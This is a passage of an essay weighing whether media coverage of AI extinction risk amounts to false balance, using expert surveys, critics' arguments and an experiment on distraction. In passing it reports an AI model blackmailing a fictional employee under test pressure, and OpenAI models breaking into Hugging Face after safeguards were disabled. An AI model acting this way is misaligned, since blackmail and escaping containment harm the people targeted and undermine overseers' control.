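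The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was in the 40–60% range before the event. Changes in wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap with the AI researchers' 5%, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be worried already. Attributing either of these higher figures to "AI experts" would be misleading.

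Public statements are even weaker evidence of how opinion is divided. In 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for the means to slow AI research, but the signatures don't show what colleagues who didn't sign think.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on the newest survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Because the respondents and questions may differ between the two surveys, comparing them cannot show whether researchers have become more cautious, though they may well have. As with the 2023 pause letter,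 support for a slowdown does not imply a particular view about extinction.

### Testing a one-to-one panel

A reader can use these figures to measure how far a broadcaster distorts expert opinion by inviting one guest from each side. Each guest gets 50% of the seats, so dividing 50% by the share of experts who hold the guest's position shows how over-represented that position is. A result of 1 means the panel matches expert opinion.

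| Position of one of the two guests | Experts who hold it | Over-representation |
|---|---|---|
| Does not accept that humans contribute to climate change | About 3% | 17 times |
| At least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar AI outcome | 38–51% | 1.0 to 1.3 times |
| Extinction is my main worry about AI | 3.4% | 15 times |

The panel roughly reflects researchers' views on the question of a 10% chance. It distorts their main worries nearly as much as the climate panel distorts scientists' views, but in favour of the person giving the warning. Using the broadest count of related worries, 10.4%, would reduce the distortion to a factor of about five.

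The AI Impacts sample may be biased. If researchers who see at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, only 17% to 26% of the people invited would hold this view. There is no evidence of a gap that large, but if it existed, the panel would over-represent these researchers by a factor of two or three. That is a real distortion, but far smaller than in the climate case.

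The choice of a 10% threshold also matters. About 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and a panel with one guest on each side would slightly under-represent them. Only about one in ten gave it at least a 25% chance, and the same panel would over-represent them by about five times. If a producer asks guests whether AI is "an existential threat", as the Munk Debate did, it is unclear which of these groups the guest who says yes represents.

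Counting guests by side also ignores how far apart their views are. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. A debate between them would pass the 10% test because one guest is above 10% and the other is below. But about three quarters of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts question on AI advances gave less than 25%, and half gave at least 5%. Neither guest's estimate is close to what many of these researchers believe.

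## Three charges against the press and whether the climate comparison holds

Critics were right to accuse American climate reporting of false balance because the dispute concerned one well-defined question, the question had identifiable experts, the evidence had led most of them to the same answer, and the coverage hid this. Critics make three charges against coverage of AI extinction risk. Some think the press gives doubters too much weight, some think it gives those who warn of the risk too much, and others think the argument between the two groups crowds out everything else.

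### Too much weight for doubters

Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer, compared coverage of AI with coverage of climate change in *The media reckons with AGI* (December 2024). In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made climate change was real and potentially catastrophic. Hashim argues that journalists then spent decades on "both-sidesism" and may be repeating the mistake with AGI, by which he means AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He complains that most journalists respond to the subject with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and dismiss it as marketing. He counters that people at AI companies sincerely expect to build AGI soon, and that independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio agree with them.

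The coverage Hashim describes does not meet the conditions for false balance. When AGI will arrive is a separate question from whether it would kill everyone. Expert opinion on AGI also did not overwhelmingly favour Hashim's view, since most of the AAAI members in the survey described earlier doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. Scoffing is also a different fault from false balance. The newspapers in the Boykoffs' study gave climate scientists and doubters equal space, whereas Hashim describes journalists who barely cover the subject at all.

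But Hashim's argument doesn't depend on a consensus. He grants that the insiders "could be wrong" and that people have wrongly predicted imminent AGI before. He asks newsrooms to take the possibility seriously, assign more reporters to it, and examine how the police and military might use such systems and whether governments are doing enough about the risks. The history of climate science supports this modest version of his argument. The IPCC's finding of a "discernible" human effect on the climate came several years after Hansen testified, so a reporter who waited for it would have missed an accurate warning.

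The best reply is that the insiders can be sincere and still be wrong. People who think AGI is achievable are more likely to take jobs building it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hashim also discloses an interest in the matter. He is grants director at Tarbell, an organisation that funds reporting on AI.

His complaint about neglect quickly became outdated. By mid-September 2026, the extinction warnings were the top story on the evening news of all three big American networks, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). Bonilla, writing for the conservative site NewsBusters, thought ABC and NBC were echoing "hysterical fears".

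### Too much weight for the warnings

Of the critics, Nirit Weiss-Blatt uses the term false balance most explicitly, in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026). She criticizes *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas in March 2026. In it the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks prominent people in AI whether this is a good time to have a child. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) divides the speakers roughly into pessimists and optimists. On Rotten Tomatoes' *The AI Doc* page, the summary of critics' opinions calls the film "a balanced inquiry", while the headline of TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) calls it an "Unproductive Both-Sides Documentary".

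Weiss-Blatt defines bothsidesism as presenting opposing views as equally valid "even when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side". In her main example, the film sets Fei-Fei Li, "a pioneering computer scientist", beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write a Harry Potter fanfic, but he also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for many years.

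To meet her own definition, Weiss-Blatt would have to show that the evidence is overwhelmingly against the warnings. She checks three claims in the film:

- Jeffrey Ladish, a researcher at Palisade Research, says an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before it did so.
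- Connor Leahy, who campaigns for controls on AI, says that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt lists the consumer, competition, privacy and other laws that already apply.
- The journalist Karen Hao says data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt replies that they accounted for about 0.1% of water use in one drought-prone Arizona county.

She makes a reasonable case that Roher should have challenged all three claims, but only the blackmail claim bears on whether people could lose control of AI. The sandwich claim is about law, and Hao's is about a present harm. A heavily engineered test can still show that a model is capable of blackmail.

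Weiss-Blatt comes closest to addressing the evidence on extinction when she quotes the newsletter writer David William Silva, who says the doomers are making an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it requires. If this argument about the burden of proof succeeds, viewers have little reason to believe the warning, but they still don't have overwhelming evidence that it is false.

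Her comparison of Li and Yudkowsky therefore relies on credentials, which do not all favour one side. Hinton and Bengio are pioneers too, and Altman and Hassabis, who both appear in the film, signed the 2023 extinction statement. Examining the speakers' reasons would be more useful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Movie Review* summarises some of them. Ladish, for example, explains instrumental convergence, an argument Weiss-Blatt does not answer.

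She also accuses the film of granting "disproportionate authority" to people who spread panic. That would make it one-sided, which is a different fault from false balance. Several reviewers she quotes also wanted Roher to challenge his guests more.

Her criticism about disclosure is stronger. The film presents Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, as standing between the two camps. She reports in the Techdirt review that his centre received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. Viewers should know about this funding when they judge whether Harris is neutral.

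The coverage of Coxon's resignation drew similar complaints. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode objects that Coxon and others gave "zero evidence" that software was about to become "hyper-sentient" and kill everyone. Coxon did give little argument, but the warnings don't depend on sentience, because a system could do great harm while pursuing a goal without feeling anything. Bode also complains that no journalist asked Coxon how he had voted, but that has no bearing on the risk.

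The science writer Philip Ball makes a more careful case in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He believes that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but complains that interviewers did not press them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face. Ball thinks the interviewer should then have asked whether that was all he had. He also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his figure of more than 10%. In a later article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god."

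These are good criticisms of the interviews, but they do not establish false balance, because AI researchers as a group do not reject the warnings. More than a third of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or higher. But the survey questions covered the next 100 years or set no deadline, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. A researcher could answer 10% in the survey and still think Hubinger's estimate far too high, so the survey only weakly supports his estimate.

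### A choice that leaves out present harms

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), published by the Intercept, Natasha Lennard rejects the terms of the debate. Whatever technology executives believe, she writes, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms that AI causes now. She finds the timing suspicious, because the executives' warnings came as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender had made the argument about distraction earlier, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, published in Scientific American.

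This charge has some force where it concerns how the press frames the subject. In September 2026 Zeteo published two essays, one from "each side of this contentious issue". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the threat of extinction is real. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Paris Marx argued that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. A reader could agree with much of both essays. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt, who has little else in common with Lennard, also complains of a "false dichotomy" between utopia and apocalypse.

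The rest of the charge is that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style uniform, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

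Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was mixed:

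| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | No |

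Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones after reading about extinction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post sympathetic to the extinction warnings, goes too far in treating this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured what people said straight after reading a few headlines, so they can't show what happens after months of coverage, or whether a newspaper that assigns reporters to cover extinction risk has fewer left to cover data centres. Lennard's complaint is largely about what companies and politicians get away with, which no survey of readers could measure.

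The experiments also don't show whether coverage was accurate, since readers might worry just as much about present harms whether the five extinction headlines they read were true or false.

Leigh Phillips answers the distraction argument from the political left in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Some critics on the left call extinction warnings "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it. Phillips concedes that earlier alarms, from the Y2K bug to fears that a particle collider would create a black hole, came to nothing. Past false alarms are a reason to demand evidence for the next one, but they can't prove it false.

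### Where the comparison with climate strains

Reporters covering climate change could ask people who had studied the climate, but nobody has studied a machine far more capable than people at everything, because none exists. AI researchers know how current models work, but whether a future model could kill everyone also depends on factors such as computer security, biology and how governments respond.

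In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price compares the AI warnings with those before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, and their managers overruled them. Price acknowledges that the engineers' expertise was unusually clear, since they had designed the system whose failure they predicted. AI researchers are warning about systems that nobody has built yet.

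This uncertainty about expertise also applies to the doubters. Ball notes that Hinton's Nobel prize does not make him an authority on everything he says about AI. LeCun's achievements likewise do not make him an authority on the risk, which he is confident is effectively zero.

Opinions about AI are also harder to sort into camps. A climate scientist could answer yes or no when asked whether humans contribute to warming. But a researcher who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% thinks extinction probably won't happen, and may also think governments should treat the risk as an emergency. A reporter could honestly quote that person on either side. The share of experts who "believe in" the risk therefore depends on the threshold a journalist chooses, as the panel calculation showed.

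Even if most experts did think extinction very unlikely, the minority who disagreed might still deserve coverage. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His rough standard is commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year among some 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He argues that the acceptable risk of extinction should be lower still. A reporter who is 99% sure that those who doubt the risk are right would therefore still have reason to cover it, because the remaining 1% chance is 100,000 times the aviation rate.

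Climate contrarians could not use this argument, because their minority view was reassuring. If they were wrong, the people who believed them would be unprepared.

One objection is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This doesn't fully answer a critic like Ball, who thinks Hubinger's number has no basis. Price's better point is that experts often have to estimate risks without good statistics, and the decision still has to be made if they refuse. It is fair to ask for a scenario and the reasons behind it, but not to dismiss a figure merely because nobody can calculate it from past extinctions.

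The principle justifies investigating a warning, but it gives no reason to think extinction is likely or to support any particular policy. False alarms can also do harm. In her Freethink essay, Weiss-Blatt lists computer surveillance and shutting down open-source models among the measures people have proposed in response to the danger.

Commercial interests are less straightforward than they were on climate, where companies that stood to lose from regulation paid to promote doubt. AI companies can profit from optimism about their products and perhaps also from fear of them. Bode thinks the warnings exaggerate what the software can do and make laws that protect the companies more likely. Lennard notes that the same people are likely to gain from investment in AI and in AI safety, but she also mentions that AI stocks had recently fallen amid the warnings, which makes the warnings look less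 like a successful sales pitch.

Nonprofits that promote the warnings have donors who care about extinction, and some of these nonprofits are rich. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. News organisations also have reasons to print frightening stories. Steve Rose, a *Guardian* writer, said in 2023 that his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as the one on best cases. These financial motives are worth disclosing, but they exist on so many sides that they can't establish who is right.

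### What an accurate report would state

The *Irish Times* columnist Hugh Linehan complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) that the coverage leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers". Nobody can yet answer the main question, but reporters could have given readers of the September 2026 story much more information.

They could have begun by stating the question. Coxon wrote about everyone dying by the end of the decade, Hubinger about the next ten years, and Christiano about an irreversible loss of control. These are different claims, and a guest who rejects one might accept another.

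A careful news report would next describe the spread of opinion. It would give the median from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, mention that a minority gave much higher answers, and add that the survey is three years old and did not cover the next ten years specifically. This is more informative than interviewing one guest from each side, and more honest than writing "experts warn" without these details.

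A news report should also give the evidence and how each side interprets it. Coxon cited the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, replied that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Readers could then see that the incident happened, that people disagree about how much of it to blame on poor security, and that a break-in is far short of extinction. Reporters should ask those who give warnings to explain the steps from such an incident to extinction, and ask those who dismiss the warnings which step they think is impossible.

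Finally, readers need to know each speaker's interests. Weiss-Blatt suggests asking who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. Reporters should ask the same questions about doubters and critics of the press. An article quoting Hashim would mention that his employer funds AI journalism, and one quoting Weiss-Blatt would mention that she writes a newsletter called "AI Panic" and has been working on a book about the subject.
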